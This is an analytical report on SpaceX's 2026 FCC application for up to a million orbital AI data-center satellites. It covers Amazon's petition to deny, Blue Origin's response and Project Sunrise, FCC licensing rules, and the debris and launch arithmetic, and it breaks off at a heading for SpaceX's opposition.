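# Amazon's objections to SpaceX's orbital data centers and Blue Origin's Project Sunrise

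## Orbital data centers, the FCC's rules and SpaceX's application of January 2026

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to one million satellites as data centers for artificial intelligence. The FCC licenses satellites through their use of radio. On 6 March Amazon's satellite subsidiary, Kuiper Systems LLC, which runs the Amazon Leo internet system, asked the agency to refuse. Thirteen days later Blue Origin, the rocket company owned by Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, applied to launch up to 51,600 data-center satellites under the name Project Sunrise. The timing raises the question of how far Amazon's objections also apply to Blue Origin's plan. On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved SpaceX's system, by then renamed Starmind, with conditions, and deferred part of the application (EconoTimes,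 *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan*, 2026). It had not yet approved any other company's orbital data centers (Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026), so Blue Origin was still waiting for an answer.

### Computing in orbit

An orbital data center is a group of satellites that do the work of a data center on the ground. They carry computer processors, run on solar power and send results to Earth. Companies are attracted by the electricity, which satellites can generate without land or a grid connection. SpaceX argued in its application that demand for AI computing was starting to exceed what could be built on land. In Converge Digest's summary, power supply, cooling and the slow growth of the grid limit construction there.

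It also gets more sun in the right orbit. A sun-synchronous orbit passes close to the poles and keeps the same angle to the Sun all year. In the dawn-dusk version, a satellite crosses the equator at about six in the morning and six in the evening local time, so it follows the line between day and night and hardly ever enters the Earth's shadow. SpaceX said satellites in its higher sun-synchronous orbits would be in sunlight more than 99% of the time, as CleanTechnica (2026) reported. Satellites in orbits closer to the equator are in shadow for roughly a third of each circuit. SpaceX planned to use those for peaks in demand and the sun-synchronous ones for steady work.

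Cooling a data center in orbit saves water but requires large panels. Processors turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. On the ground, air or water carries that heat away, but a satellite can lose it only by radiating it from panels. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, which links a surface's temperature to the power it radiates, a square metre of panel at 27 °C gives off at most about 460 watts from each face. A satellite with 100 kilowatts of processors would therefore need a panel of about 110 square metres radiating from both sides, and a larger one because the panel also absorbs heat from sunlight and the Earth. Hotter panels can be smaller because they radiate more heat per square metre.

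The satellites are large. In a letter of 29 May answering questions from the FCC, SpaceX (2026) said that each satellite it meant to fly below 600 km would weigh 3,000 kg and have a total area of 800 square metres, including 100 for the body and radiator. By November the published size was 70 to 75 metres, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026).

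The satellites would pass data by laser to one another and to Starlink, SpaceX's existing internet satellites, which would send the results down to ground stations. The lasers also matter to the legal dispute, because SpaceX based most of its waiver requests on how little radio the system would use.

There are serious doubts about whether the plan can work at the scale SpaceX described. A million satellites of 3,000 kg each would weigh three million tonnes, and SpaceX's largest rocket, Starship, was still making test flights in mid-November 2026, one of which is pictured in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026). SpaceX promised "little operating or maintenance cost", but no technician can reach a failed processor in orbit, so an operator has to build in spares or accept the loss. The analyst firm Forrester, in *SpaceX's Million-Satellite Ambition*,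 thought the plan ran into "some harsh realities" and wondered about its timing, since the filing coincided with other company news. Matt Garman, who heads Amazon's cloud business AWS, also spoke against the plan soon after the filing, according to a reader's comment under IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites* (2026). AWS sells computing from data centers on the ground, so he had an interest in the matter. After the FCC approved the plan, CircleID still listed technical feasibility and crowding in orbit among the open questions in *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

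### How the FCC handles a satellite application

The FCC, a communications regulator, decides these cases because satellites use radio. It assigns frequencies to commercial users so that they do not interfere with one another, and a US company needs its approval to exchange radio signals with its satellites. Smith counted five American companies among the nine on a list of orbital data center projects kept by the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with the safe use of space. All five need FCC approval, even if lasers carry nearly all their traffic. Over the years the FCC has attached other duties to the radio license, and the most important here are its rules on space debris.

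The Space Bureau, the FCC staff office for satellites, first checks whether an application is complete enough to consider. If it is, the bureau accepts it for filing and publishes a notice. Acceptance does not mean the bureau has judged the application's merits. The notice opens a period in which anyone may comment or file a petition to deny, a formal request that the FCC refuse the application. The applicant answers the petitions in an opposition, and the petitioners may reply. Staff can ask the applicant further questions at any stage.

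The Bureau then decides the case itself or passes it to the commissioners for a vote. Much of the work never reaches the commissioners. For example, the FCC's *Actions Taken* (2026), a regular list of decisions, records a temporary authorization that the Bureau granted SpaceX in July 2026 "pursuant to delegated authority", meaning on the commissioners' behalf. In the orbital data center case, the FCC chose "permit-but-disclose" procedures, which let companies argue their case to officials in private meetings if they put an account of what they said on the public record.

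Part 25 of the FCC's regulations governed satellite applications when SpaceX and Blue Origin filed theirs. Section 25.112 required the FCC to return any application that had missing answers, contradicted itself or did not substantially comply with the rules, unless the applicant requested a waiver or the agency granted one on its own initiative.

Section 25.114 lists what an application must contain. An operator of satellites in low Earth orbit must give the number of orbital planes (the separate tracks around the Earth), the number of satellites in each, and the altitude and tilt of the orbits. Much of this goes on a standard form, Schedule S. In a required plan for limiting debris, the applicant must state whether the chance that small debris will disable a satellite and prevent its disposal is 1 in 100 or less. The threshold is 1 in 1,000 for a collision with a large object and 1 in 10,000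 for a falling satellite hurting someone on the ground. Satellites below 2,000 km must normally re-enter the atmosphere within five years of finishing their work.

The FCC does not require applicants to prove that their venture will be profitable. It relies on deadlines and a financial guarantee to deter warehousing, the practice of holding spectrum or orbits without a real intention to use them. Section 25.164 requires a licensee to deploy half of its system within six years and all of it within nine. Section 25.165 requires a surety bond, which rises from $1 million to $5 million and which the licensee forfeits if it fails to deploy as required. These are real constraints for a system of ordinary size. A licensee with a million satellites would have to launch about 230 a day for six years and then about 460 a day for three more, but its bond would be trivial, at most $5 per satellite.

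Part 25 also provided for processing rounds, in which the FCC groups rival applications from one period and determines which systems have priority in the spectrum. If the agency licensed systems strictly in order of arrival, the first applicant in a frequency band could shut out all later ones. One round opened on 5 June 2026 for the Ku- and Ka-bands, the radio frequencies between 10.7 and 30 GHz that satellite internet depends on. New applicants had until 6 July to join, and SpaceX and Amazon were already in the queue, according to the Journal of Space Commerce's *FCC Opens Third Spectrum Processing Round for Satellite Broadband Operators* (2026).

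### The 2026 overhaul of the rules

While the two applications were pending, the FCC replaced Part 25 of its rules with a new Part 100, which it called a "licensing assembly line". The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2025) had proposed the change in the autumn of 2025, and the commissioners approved it unanimously on 22 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The new rules favor approval. The FCC now presumes that an application that complies with them serves the public interest, as Perry and Goel (2026) explain in *Ground Control to Major Reform*. The presumption does not apply in seven situations, including when the applicant requests a waiver, so it would not have applied to an application like SpaceX's, which had four waiver requests. Part 100 also formalizes an informal FCC practice by allowing the agency to grant a license before the applicant has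 submitted its final debris plan. The licensee then cannot assemble the satellites for flight, launch them or operate them until the FCC has approved the plan.

Of the FCC's changes, those to milestones and bonds affect the orbital data centers most directly. Processing rounds are now voluntary and run every year from January to October in bands that the Space Bureau selects. A company that joins a round gets a place in the order of spectrum priority but accepts stricter requirements, while one that stays out posts no bond and has much more time to meet its milestones. The table compares the old and new terms, as Perry and Goel and DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026) describe them.

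| | Part 25 | Part 100, inside a processing round | Part 100, outside a processing round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment milestones | 50% in six years, 100% in nine | 50% in six years, 100% in nine | One satellite in seven years, 10% in nine, 50% in 12, 100% in 14 |
| Surety bond | Rises from $1 million to $5 million | Starts at $10 million, falls to zero at 90% deployment | None |

The longer timetable comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use between countries. A company can meet the ITU's first deadline, at seven years, with a single working satellite that stays in place for 90 days, even if it has permission to launch thousands.

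The order did not automatically apply to SpaceX or Blue Origin. Most of it was to take effect 60 days after official publication, and the central licensing provisions only after a further White House review. Applications still pending on the effective date would generally continue under the rules in force when they were filed, according to Perry and Goel. SpaceX had filed in January and Blue Origin in March, so Part 25 was the starting point for both. Even so, the deadlines in SpaceX's November license, which run from 2033 to 2040, match the new 14-year timetable rather than the old nine-year one.

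On 30 September 2026, the FCC also voted to exempt space activities from certain federal environmental rules (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*).

### What SpaceX asked for

SpaceX said in its application that it wanted to "accommodate the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and it called the satellites a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization". The term comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 proposed ranking civilizations by their energy use. A civilization at the second level can harness the whole energy output of its star.

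SpaceX sought authority for up to one million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). For comparison, Smith puts SpaceX's plans for Starlink at 42,000 satellites. Some of the new satellites would fly in sun-synchronous orbits and others in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, all within orbital shells up to 50 km thick. SpaceX intended to build different versions for different shells. CleanTechnica noted that the application disclosed little about the satellites' size, mass or exact orbits.

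For radio, SpaceX asked to use part of the Ka-band on a "non-interference, unprotected basis", meaning it would have to avoid disturbing other licensed users and could not complain if they disturbed its own satellites. In the May letter it described these radios as "cold backup only", for the rare case in which a satellite's lasers fail, and said that normally no satellites would be transmitting on them. That answers much of the worry about interference. But the radios would come on only when something had gone wrong, and SpaceX warned in the same letter that any restrictions beyond the normal rules could mean losing satellites. Having to give way to other users therefore makes the radios an awkward backup to rely on in an emergency.

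SpaceX did not submit a full description of its orbits. On Schedule S it entered beam data only for representative orbital planes and three representative altitudes (500, 1,000 and 2,000 km), saying there were too many possible combinations to list. It blamed some other gaps on the form, which accepts only one fixed channel plan and, because of an apparent software error, would not accept uplink channels. Those complaints about the form sound reasonable, but they do not explain why SpaceX could not yet say how many of the million satellites it wanted would fly at each altitude. SpaceX gave a sample layout in March. In May, when the FCC asked whether this was the actual layout, SpaceX called it "only representative" and sent a new table of orbits.

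The application had a wider gap on orbital debris. In the questions that led to the May letter, FCC staff described it as "missing certain orbital debris information required by the Commission's rules". By then, the Bureau had accepted the application for filing almost four months earlier, and the comment period had ended. SpaceX responded with a collision analysis for the satellites below 600 km, about a fifth of the total. It asked the FCC to approve the whole fleet on the condition that SpaceX show compliance for the higher satellites before deploying them. It also requested a waiver so that it could send satellites from above 600 km into other orbits around the Earth or the Sun at the end of their lives, instead of bringing them down through the atmosphere.

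In that analysis, SpaceX calculated that a failed satellite drifting down would have a chance of between 2.7 and 7 in 10,000 of hitting a large object, within the threshold of 10 in 10,000. It counted only the body and radiator, 100 of the 800 square metres, because its tests indicated that a hit on the thin solar arrays would produce very little debris. The chance of a collision grows roughly in proportion to area, so if SpaceX had counted even half the full area, all four of its results would have been over the threshold. Whether the omission is fair depends on those impact tests, which SpaceX mentions in one sentence of the letter and does not document.

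### The waivers

An applicant seeking a waiver of an FCC rule must show good cause, which means special circumstances and a public benefit that outweighs strict application of the rule. SpaceX made its case in a separate filing, *Waiver Requests* (2026). It asked the FCC to grant relief from the limits of Schedule S, consider the application outside a processing round, and exempt the system from the milestones and the bond.

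SpaceX argued that the FCC should waive the processing round because a system that neither causes interference nor claims protection from it cannot prevent others from using the band. The FCC had waived the procedure on similar grounds before, for the satellite phone company Iridium among others. SpaceX also argued that waiting for a round would only delay a useful service, and that its record of launching satellites made the benefits "foreseeable rather than speculative".

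SpaceX made a similar argument about milestones and the bond. The FCC had adopted both to prevent warehousing, and SpaceX said it would have nothing to warehouse because it would hold no priority in the spectrum. It added that the FCC had seen "little benefit to adding the cost of a bond" to systems without priority, and had proposed in 2025 to free systems outside processing rounds from both bonds and milestones. According to DLA Piper, however, the 2025 proposal would have kept a bond for any system of 200 or more satellites, whether or not it was in a processing round. The final rules of July 2026 dropped that threshold and gave SpaceX's side most of what it wanted on bonds, but systems outside a round still have milestone deadlines, though later ones.

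SpaceX's reasoning is sound for radio interference, because a satellite that almost never transmits leaves nearly all of the band to other users. But a million satellites would also occupy physical space, and SpaceX made no argument about that in its waiver requests. It based its claim that it would "not materially preclude future systems" only on its promises about interference. Another operator that wanted the same altitudes would have to fly among SpaceX's satellites or go elsewhere, however little those satellites transmitted. A license without deadlines would also have let SpaceX keep its claim to those altitudes indefinitely without launching the satellites.

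The Space Bureau accepted the application for filing on 4 February, five days after SpaceX submitted it, and invited comment on the application, including the waivers. It set 6 March as the deadline for comments and petitions to deny, 16 March for SpaceX's response and 23 March for replies. Amazon's subsidiary filed its petition on the last day allowed.

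## Amazon's petition against the SpaceX application, 6 March 2026

Two lawyers at Kuiper Systems submitted the 13-page petition under the name Amazon Leo. Amazon Leo (2026) told the FCC that SpaceX had filed "a speculative placeholder rather than a complete application", and that the agency should send the application back because too much was missing. In case the FCC considered the plan anyway, Amazon added that a million satellites would let SpaceX control access to low Earth orbit.

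### What Amazon wanted the FCC to do

In its main argument, Amazon asked the FCC to dismiss SpaceX's application without prejudice, which would close the file without a ruling on the merits. Amazon said SpaceX could then refile "when and if it can produce serious and credible plans". In the last line of the petition, Amazon went further and wrote that the FCC "must deny the Application". SpaceX had claimed no priority in the spectrum that it could lose by refiling, so a dismissal would mainly have delayed it.

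If the FCC continued to consider the application, Amazon wanted it to demand the missing technical details and weigh the effects on competition, warehousing and the handling of conjunctions, which are predicted close approaches between objects in orbit. It also wanted the commissioners themselves to decide. Amazon did not suggest a smaller number of satellites or any license conditions, so it gave the FCC little help if the agency wanted to approve the plan with limits.

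Amazon relied on Section 25.112, the rule on returning incomplete applications, and cited two precedents. In 2006 the FCC upheld the dismissal of satellite applications from Pegasus Development because they lacked information on orbital debris. In 2015 it dismissed a request from Spectrum Five because the technical information was incomplete. The Pegasus case fits SpaceX better because the rule made an exception for applicants who asked for a waiver. In its *Waiver Requests*, SpaceX had asked for relief from the limits of Schedule S, the technical form, but not from the debris rules. The Space Bureau had accepted the application a month earlier, so Amazon needed the staff to reverse their own decision.

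### Missing data on the satellites and their orbits

Amazon first objected that SpaceX's technical description was incomplete. SpaceX had supplied partial data for three satellites, which Amazon calculated to be 0.0003% of the system. It had not specified its orbital planes, the number of satellites in each, or the size of the satellites.

The percentage is a little unfair, because a large system repeats a few designs many times. An applicant could describe one well with three examples if it also explained the pattern, but SpaceX did not. *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, an attachment to SpaceX's application, described the orbits in one paragraph, which gave an altitude range and two types of orbit but no list of planes. The satellites turned out to be about as long as a jumbo jet, but the attachment disclosed only that they would measure more than 10 cm in their smallest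 dimension, the point at which the FCC presumes that radar can track them.

Amazon also pointed out that SpaceX had requested a tolerance of 100 km at either end of its altitude range. The satellites could therefore have flown anywhere from 400 to 2,100 km, nearly all of usable low Earth orbit.

SpaceX had blamed some of the gaps on Schedule S. Amazon answered that applicants with complicated systems normally attach spreadsheets, and that SpaceX had done so itself in 2023, when it sent extra technical data and 16 antenna files with Starlink applications. This is a good answer, but Amazon went too far in suggesting that SpaceX had attached no supplement this time, since it had attached one that lacked a table of orbits.

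Later events favor Amazon on this point. Ten days after the petition, SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) included a sample layout of 998,240 satellites in four groups, all between 686 and 1,002 km. So SpaceX could have given the FCC much more detail in January. By late May it had changed the plan again and put about a fifth of the satellites below 600 km. In November the published range was 500 to 1,002 km, according to Szondy, about a third as wide as the range in the application.

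The missing data matter more for collisions than for radio interference. Amazon argued that other operators need to know a new system's orbits and transmissions to judge how it would affect them. SpaceX planned to use its radios only as a backup, so an incomplete list of antenna patterns would probably have done limited harm. But without the orbits, nobody could calculate how often the satellites would come close to others. Amazon described the system as "two orders of magnitude" larger than everything now in orbit, which is slightly high. Aviation Week reported 14,300 active satellites at the end of 2025, so a million would be about 70 times as many.

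### Collisions and maneuvers

SpaceX devoted more than ten pages to space safety, and Amazon complained that most of them repeated the wording of the rules. The attachment largely supports this complaint. On two points, SpaceX promised to comply but gave no calculations. The FCC wanted SpaceX to show that each satellite would meet its limit on the probability of collisions with large objects, and SpaceX replied that it "will assess and limit" that probability. The FCC also wanted to know whether any parts would survive re-entry and land with dangerous force. SpaceX said it would either design the satellites so that none did, or show later that the risk to people was low enough.

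Amazon tried to embarrass SpaceX by recalling how closely SpaceX checks other operators' safety plans. In a July 2025 filing, for instance, SpaceX had examined whether rivals counted every object near their orbits and kept enough fuel both to avoid collisions and to deorbit. The comparison shows that SpaceX knew what a proper analysis contains, though not that its own satellites would be unsafe.

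Amazon overstated its case when it said SpaceX had offered no analysis "at all" on these matters. The FCC's standard lets an applicant assume zero collision risk while a satellite can maneuver effectively. SpaceX relied on that assumption and supported it by saying its satellites would move whenever the chance of a collision exceeded 1 in 100,000, a stricter threshold than the 1 in 10,000 NASA recommends.

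A stricter threshold also means more maneuvers, because satellites have to move for smaller risks. Amazon predicted "near-continuous" avoidance maneuvers, more than existing warning and coordination systems could handle, but it did not estimate how many. The number of pairs that could in principle meet grows with the square of the number of satellites. Today's 14,300 active satellites make about 100 million pairs. A million new ones would add about 500 billion pairs among themselves, which SpaceX could keep apart by flying them in orderly rows. They would also add about 14 billion pairs with the satellites already there, about 140 times as many as all the pairs today. These counts show roughly how the problem would grow, but they are a poor guide to the number of maneuvers, because most of those pairs would fly at different altitudes and never come near each other.

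Amazon also cited a July 2025 report to the FCC in which SpaceX said that it normally expects a satellite passing through its shells to move out of the way first, and that it keeps the option of moving its own satellite later if the danger remains. Because SpaceX's satellites would be spread over most altitudes, nearly every other operator would at some stage pass through those shells and have to plan maneuvers and use fuel to avoid them. In its application, SpaceX promised to take responsibility for maneuvers where coordination was not possible, which covers some of these cases.

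### Getting rid of old satellites

SpaceX had sensible reasons for wanting to send some old satellites into orbits above 2,000 km or around the Sun instead of down into the atmosphere. They would not have to pass through the crowded lower orbits again, and fewer would burn up. SpaceX also mentioned recycling the hardware one day.

SpaceX had not chosen the disposal orbits or said which satellites would go where. Amazon could not tell whether SpaceX meant to leave dead satellites beyond the geostationary ring, 35,786 km up, or below it. SpaceX's two conditions were that the dead satellites should take more than 200 years to sink back to 2,000 km and that the chance of a collision should stay below 1 in 100 for a century. Amazon warned that at this scale collisions between dead satellites could become "a regular occurrence".

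The numbers support the warning, at least as an upper limit. If all one million satellites went into such orbits and each had a 1 in 100 chance of a collision, about 10,000 would be hit within a century, an average of 100 a year. The true number would be higher if SpaceX kept replacing old satellites and put the replacements in the same orbits, and lower if it did better than its limit or put many satellites elsewhere.

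SpaceX said it had "demonstrated" a satellite disposal success rate above 99%. Amazon calculated that even at 99%, disposal would fail for 10,000 of a million satellites, more than three times the number in Amazon Leo's planned first system. If SpaceX replaced a fifth of the fleet every year, about 2,000 disposals would fail annually at that rate.

Amazon misstated the rule when it wrote of a "99% threshold". The text that SpaceX reproduced in its attachment requires a success rate of only 90% and sets 99% as a goal for large systems. The error does not weaken Amazon's point, because a million-satellite system with a 90% success rate would have 100,000 failures.

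Amazon also doubted the 99% figure, because it came from Starlink and the data-center satellites would have a "fundamentally different" design. SpaceX planned to reuse Starlink's propulsion technology, so its record is some evidence, but the new satellites are far larger and many would fly much higher. If disposal fails, air drag pulls a dead satellite down from 500 km within years, while one at 1,000 km can stay up for decades or centuries.

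### Whether SpaceX meant to build it

Amazon also claimed that SpaceX had no real plan to deploy the system. It wrote that the application was at best "an exercise in publicity and messaging" and at worst an attempt to claim a large part of low Earth orbit without using it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and a rival of Musk's in AI, also called the proposal "ridiculous" because of its economics, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon LEO Asks FCC to Deny SpaceX's Spaced-Based Data Center Proposal* (2026).

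As evidence, Amazon noted that SpaceX always asked for "up to" one million satellites and never said it would launch that many. Applicants often use that phrase, and Blue Origin did so thirteen days later, so it is weak evidence by itself. It is stronger alongside SpaceX's request to waive the milestones and the bond, which would have left SpaceX with a maximum number of satellites but no minimum.

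SpaceX had also not filed with the International Telecommunication Union, which it must do to get international priority in the use of its frequencies. In the attachment, SpaceX confirmed this and said it would file "at the appropriate time". Amazon took the omission as a sign that the plan was not ready, since a filing requires the orbital details that SpaceX had left out. This is weak evidence, because a company that wants its radios only as an unprotected backup has less reason to hurry, and Blue Origin's *Application* (2026) contains almost the same statement.

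Amazon's most pointed evidence was SpaceX's own comments on the FCC's overhaul of its satellite rules. On 20 January 2026, ten days before it applied for the million satellites, SpaceX urged the agency to set bonds high enough "to deter speculative applications" and to enforce milestones strictly. It warned that weak deployment requirements would let companies "warehouse valuable spectrum and deny resources to competitors". On 18 February, with its application pending, SpaceX complained that speculative filings could hold up improvements to working satellite systems, because operators would have to prove they did not disturb "non-existent systems".

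The quotations are awkward for SpaceX, but they do not quite show hypocrisy. Its comments dealt mainly with systems that join a processing round and gain priority in the spectrum, and it had asked to stay outside any round. SpaceX could consistently support strict deadlines for systems with priority while opposing deadlines for systems without it.

That defense works less well for orbits, because the 2015 FCC order that Amazon quoted defines warehousing to include "preemptive rights to use spectrum and orbital resources". But the definition refers to rights, and SpaceX had not asked for an exclusive right to any altitude. Amazon feared that SpaceX would control orbits in practice, which the definition does not clearly cover.

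### The launch arithmetic

Amazon also argued that nobody could launch a million satellites in a reasonable time. The world launched 4,526 satellites in 2025, a record. At that rate, one million would take about 221 years, even if every rocket on Earth carried nothing else. If each satellite lasted five years, as Amazon assumed, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year, 44 times the 2025 total.

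The two calculations are inconsistent, which makes Amazon's first figure too favorable to SpaceX. If satellites last five years and the world launches 4,526 a year, as it did in 2025, the fleet would stop growing at about 22,600 because each new satellite would only replace one that had been lost, so SpaceX would never reach a million at that rate.

Amazon also counted satellites without regard to weight, because SpaceX had not yet disclosed how much its satellites would weigh. Of the satellites launched in 2025, 98% weighed under 1,200 kg, according to BryceTech's industry review, *Global Orbital Space Launches*. In May SpaceX said its lower-flying satellites would weigh 3,000 kg each. The table repeats Amazon's calculation by mass, assuming the higher satellites weigh the same. The tonnage for 2025 comes from *Satellite statistics* on astronomer Jonathan McDowell's website, Jonathan's Space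 Pages.

| | By number | By mass |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1,000,000 satellites | 3,000,000 tonnes |
| Launched worldwide in 2025 | 4,526 satellites | 3,194 tonnes |
| Time needed at the 2025 rate | 221 years | 939 years |
| Yearly replacements with a five-year life | 200,000 satellites | 600,000 tonnes |
| Replacements compared with 2025 | 44 times | 188 times |

BryceTech estimated the mass launched in 2025 at only 2,700 tonnes, which would stretch the 939 years to about 1,100.

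All these results depend on launch rates staying at their 2025 level, but rates have been rising quickly. BryceTech found that the number of satellites launched grew by 54% from 2024 to 2025. If that growth continued every year, it would take about ten years to launch a million satellites. But one year of growth is a poor basis for a forecast. Matching it in 2026 would require nearly 7,000 satellites, and Jonathan's Space Pages had counted 3,244 partway through the year.

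SpaceX's plan depends on Starship, which is meant to be fully reusable, rather than on that trend. In its response to the petition, SpaceX said that such rockets could put "millions of tons of mass per year" into orbit "when launching at rate". One million tonnes a year would be more than 300 times what the world launched in 2025. At that rate, launching the first million satellites would take three years, and the yearly replacements would use 60% of the capacity.

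If one Starship carries 100 tonnes, launching one million tonnes a year would take 10,000 flights, or about 27 a day. Replacement satellites alone would need about 16 flights a day for as long as the system operated. By comparison, BryceTech's figures imply about 330 orbital launches of all kinds worldwide in 2025.

So Amazon's figure of 221 years is not a forecast. Amazon allowed for an exception, "a significant and unprecedented increase in global launch capacity", which SpaceX says Starship will bring. SpaceX's claim deserves some weight, since the company launched 85% of the world's satellites in 2025. But it would have to increase the mass it launches several hundredfold, and its application contained no schedule for doing so.

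### If the plan is serious

In the last part of the petition, Amazon instead treated the million satellites as real. Lawyers call this arguing in the alternative. For example, a tenant sued over a broken window may say that he did not break it, and that if he did, it was already cracked. Only one of the arguments has to succeed. US federal courts expressly allow parties to make inconsistent claims, and lawyers also make them before agencies such as the FCC. Amazon did not know how the FCC would see the application, so it prepared for both possibilities.

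The arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a license can affect other companies even if the satellites never fly. Amazon warned that every operator in low Earth orbit would have to "plan around a constellation that may never exist". The FCC's debris rules make this plausible, because they require an applicant to identify planned or working satellites that may pose a collision risk in its chosen orbits. Later applicants would therefore have to account for SpaceX's system even if it had not been launched. Amazon added that approval would complicate international talks on sharing spectrum and orbits, and would anger foreign regulators who already worried about American companies taking too much of both.

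Amazon's other warnings apply only if SpaceX actually launches the satellites. Amazon said the system would make SpaceX "the de facto gatekeeper to space", since other companies would have to arrange their own systems around it. Peter Plavchan, an astronomer at George Mason University, independently reached a similar view, telling Broadband Breakfast that a system filling every useful altitude close to its capacity would "prevent all other actors" from using those orbits.

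Amazon also argued that the system would be a "wall" of satellites that made launches harder. Before a launch, the operator checks the planned path for close approaches during the three hours after the payload reaches 150 km, when a new satellite usually cannot yet maneuver out of danger. With more objects in the way, fewer launch times are safe. The checks also become more accurate as the launch approaches, so Amazon expected more last-minute cancellations. It admitted that SpaceX's own launches would suffer too, but did not consider that this gives SpaceX a strong reason to keep gaps in its system.

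Amazon was especially concerned about sun-synchronous orbits, which are used by satellites for disaster response and national security. SpaceX's sample layout, published after the petition, lends some support to this concern. About half of the satellites would fly in 44 sun-synchronous rings, each with more than 11,000 satellites spaced roughly 4 km apart. A satellite at the same altitude as a ring but in a different plane would cross it twice per orbit.

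The same layout weakens Amazon's broader claim that SpaceX would cover nearly all of low Earth orbit. The four groups overlap in pairs and occupy only about 115 km of the 1,500 km of altitude SpaceX had requested. Other operators could fly above, below or between them, although those going higher would have to cross them. Amazon was also concerned about its own satellites, which fly at around 600 km. The sample layout put no satellites in that region, but the concern was reasonable because the version SpaceX submitted in May put about 200,000 satellites below 600 km.

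Amazon did not discuss a more likely outcome, in which SpaceX launches a large fraction of the system and stops. A fleet of 100,000 satellites would be seven times the number working today. It would weigh 300,000 tonnes and take about 3,000 Starship flights, which is a lot but no longer absurd. Such a fleet could crowd the best orbits, and Amazon's calculations about a million satellites do not rule it out.

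Amazon argued that the commissioners should vote on the application rather than leave it to the Space Bureau, because it raised new questions. It listed three earlier systems that the commissioners had approved themselves: SpaceX's first in 2018, Amazon's own in 2020 and SpaceX's second in 2022. However, the Bureau had approved another large system, Amazon's second-generation one, on 10 February 2026, less than a month before the petition.

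The Secure World Foundation, an independent group, supported closer scrutiny. It filed its *Comments on SpaceX's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026) on the same day as Amazon's petition. In a later summary of its position, it wrote that three such proposals, from SpaceX, Blue Origin and a company called Starcloud, raise questions beyond the FCC's "routine licensing practice and expertise". That supports Amazon's request for a careful decision, but it also casts doubt on whether a vote of the commissioners would be enough, since they run the same agency.

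Senators had already discussed how closely the FCC should review satellite applications. In early February, the Senate was considering a bill with a provision that would have automatically approved applications if the FCC did not act within 18 months. Senator Maria Cantwell raised SpaceX's plan as a concern, and the bill's sponsor, Ted Cruz, removed the provision, Broadband Breakfast reported.

### Blue Origin's comments of the same day

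Blue Origin also wrote to the FCC on 6 March, and was less critical than Amazon. According to SpaceX, Blue Origin accepted that several operators can share low Earth orbit effectively. It asked the agency to state on SpaceX's license that it gives no right to particular orbital shells. SpaceX called this a "truism" and objected that Blue Origin wanted the statement on SpaceX's license only. SpaceX also counted Blue Origin among the competitors that had raised fears about congestion and collisions.

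Blue Origin does not appear to have asked the FCC to deny the application, although RCR Wireless' *A face-off in space* reported that it had. SpaceX, which had no motive to make a rival look friendly, cited Blue Origin's filing as comments and those of Amazon and the satellite company Viasat as petitions to deny. Blue Origin also asked for a condition on the license, which would make little sense if it wanted the FCC to refuse the license.

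Even if SpaceX was right that the condition stated the obvious, it would have stopped SpaceX from later claiming that the FCC had reserved an altitude for it, for example in a dispute over which company should move. The condition would not have cleared any space for other operators. But a company about to propose its own data-center satellites at many of the same altitudes would have gained more from an approval that gave SpaceX no exclusive claim to orbits than from the dismissal Amazon wanted.

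## The replies from the FCC chairman and SpaceX, and Amazon's own missed deadline

Brendan Carr, the chairman of the FCC, which had to decide the case, publicly answered Amazon's petition within five days. On 11 March he wrote on X that Amazon would "fall roughly 1,000 satellites short of meeting its upcoming deployment milestone" and should attend to that instead of "filing petitions against companies that are putting thousands of satellites in orbit". The license for Amazon's internet satellites gave the company until 30 July to deploy half of its planned 3,232. It had 212 in orbit at the time of Carr's post, according to Via Satellite's *Amazon’s Petition to Deny SpaceX Orbital Data Constellation Draws Criticism*.

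Carr went further in a Reuters interview the same day, saying, "I don't anticipate the Amazon filing will get much traction here."

### Carr's rebuke

Carr touched only on Amazon's argument about how long the launches would take. He joked to Shepardson that, given Amazon's own pace, he could see why the company thought others would need centuries. But Amazon had based its figure on all launches worldwide in 2025, most of which were SpaceX's.

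Carr did not address Amazon's main argument, that SpaceX had left required information out of its application. Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Not Receptive to Amazon’s Petition to Deny SpaceX Application* (2026) presented that argument alongside his post. The number of satellites Amazon has launched has no bearing on whether SpaceX described its orbits properly. Gizmodo's *Feds to Amazon* described Carr's point about Amazon's slow progress as valid but also called SpaceX's application "undeniably vague".

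If anything, Amazon's record supports its doubts about SpaceX's million satellites. Amazon had plenty of money, a license and contracts with four launch companies, but it still could not get 1,616 satellites into orbit in six years. SpaceX has its own rockets and is much better placed to launch satellites, but its plan called for about 600 times as many.

Journalists were more surprised that FCC chairman Carr had commented than that the companies were quarreling. Satellite companies often contest one another's applications, as Ars Technica's *FCC chair blasts Amazon after it criticizes SpaceX megaconstellation* (2026) pointed out, but the chairman does not usually comment while a case is open. When Carr did, SpaceX still had five days to answer the petition and Amazon had twelve to reply. Jalopnik's *FCC Chairman Defends SpaceX By Cyberbullying Amazon* wrote that his post "sure makes the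 FCC look like it has a favorite company". It added that SpaceX had objected in the same way to the plans of a rival, AST SpaceMobile, the year before.

The criticism has some force because Carr leads the agency whose staff were handling the application, so a prediction from him that a petition will fail is more than an outsider's opinion. But the staff did not act as if he had settled the matter. In May they asked SpaceX for missing information about orbital debris, one of the gaps Amazon had complained about.

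### SpaceX's opposition of 16 March

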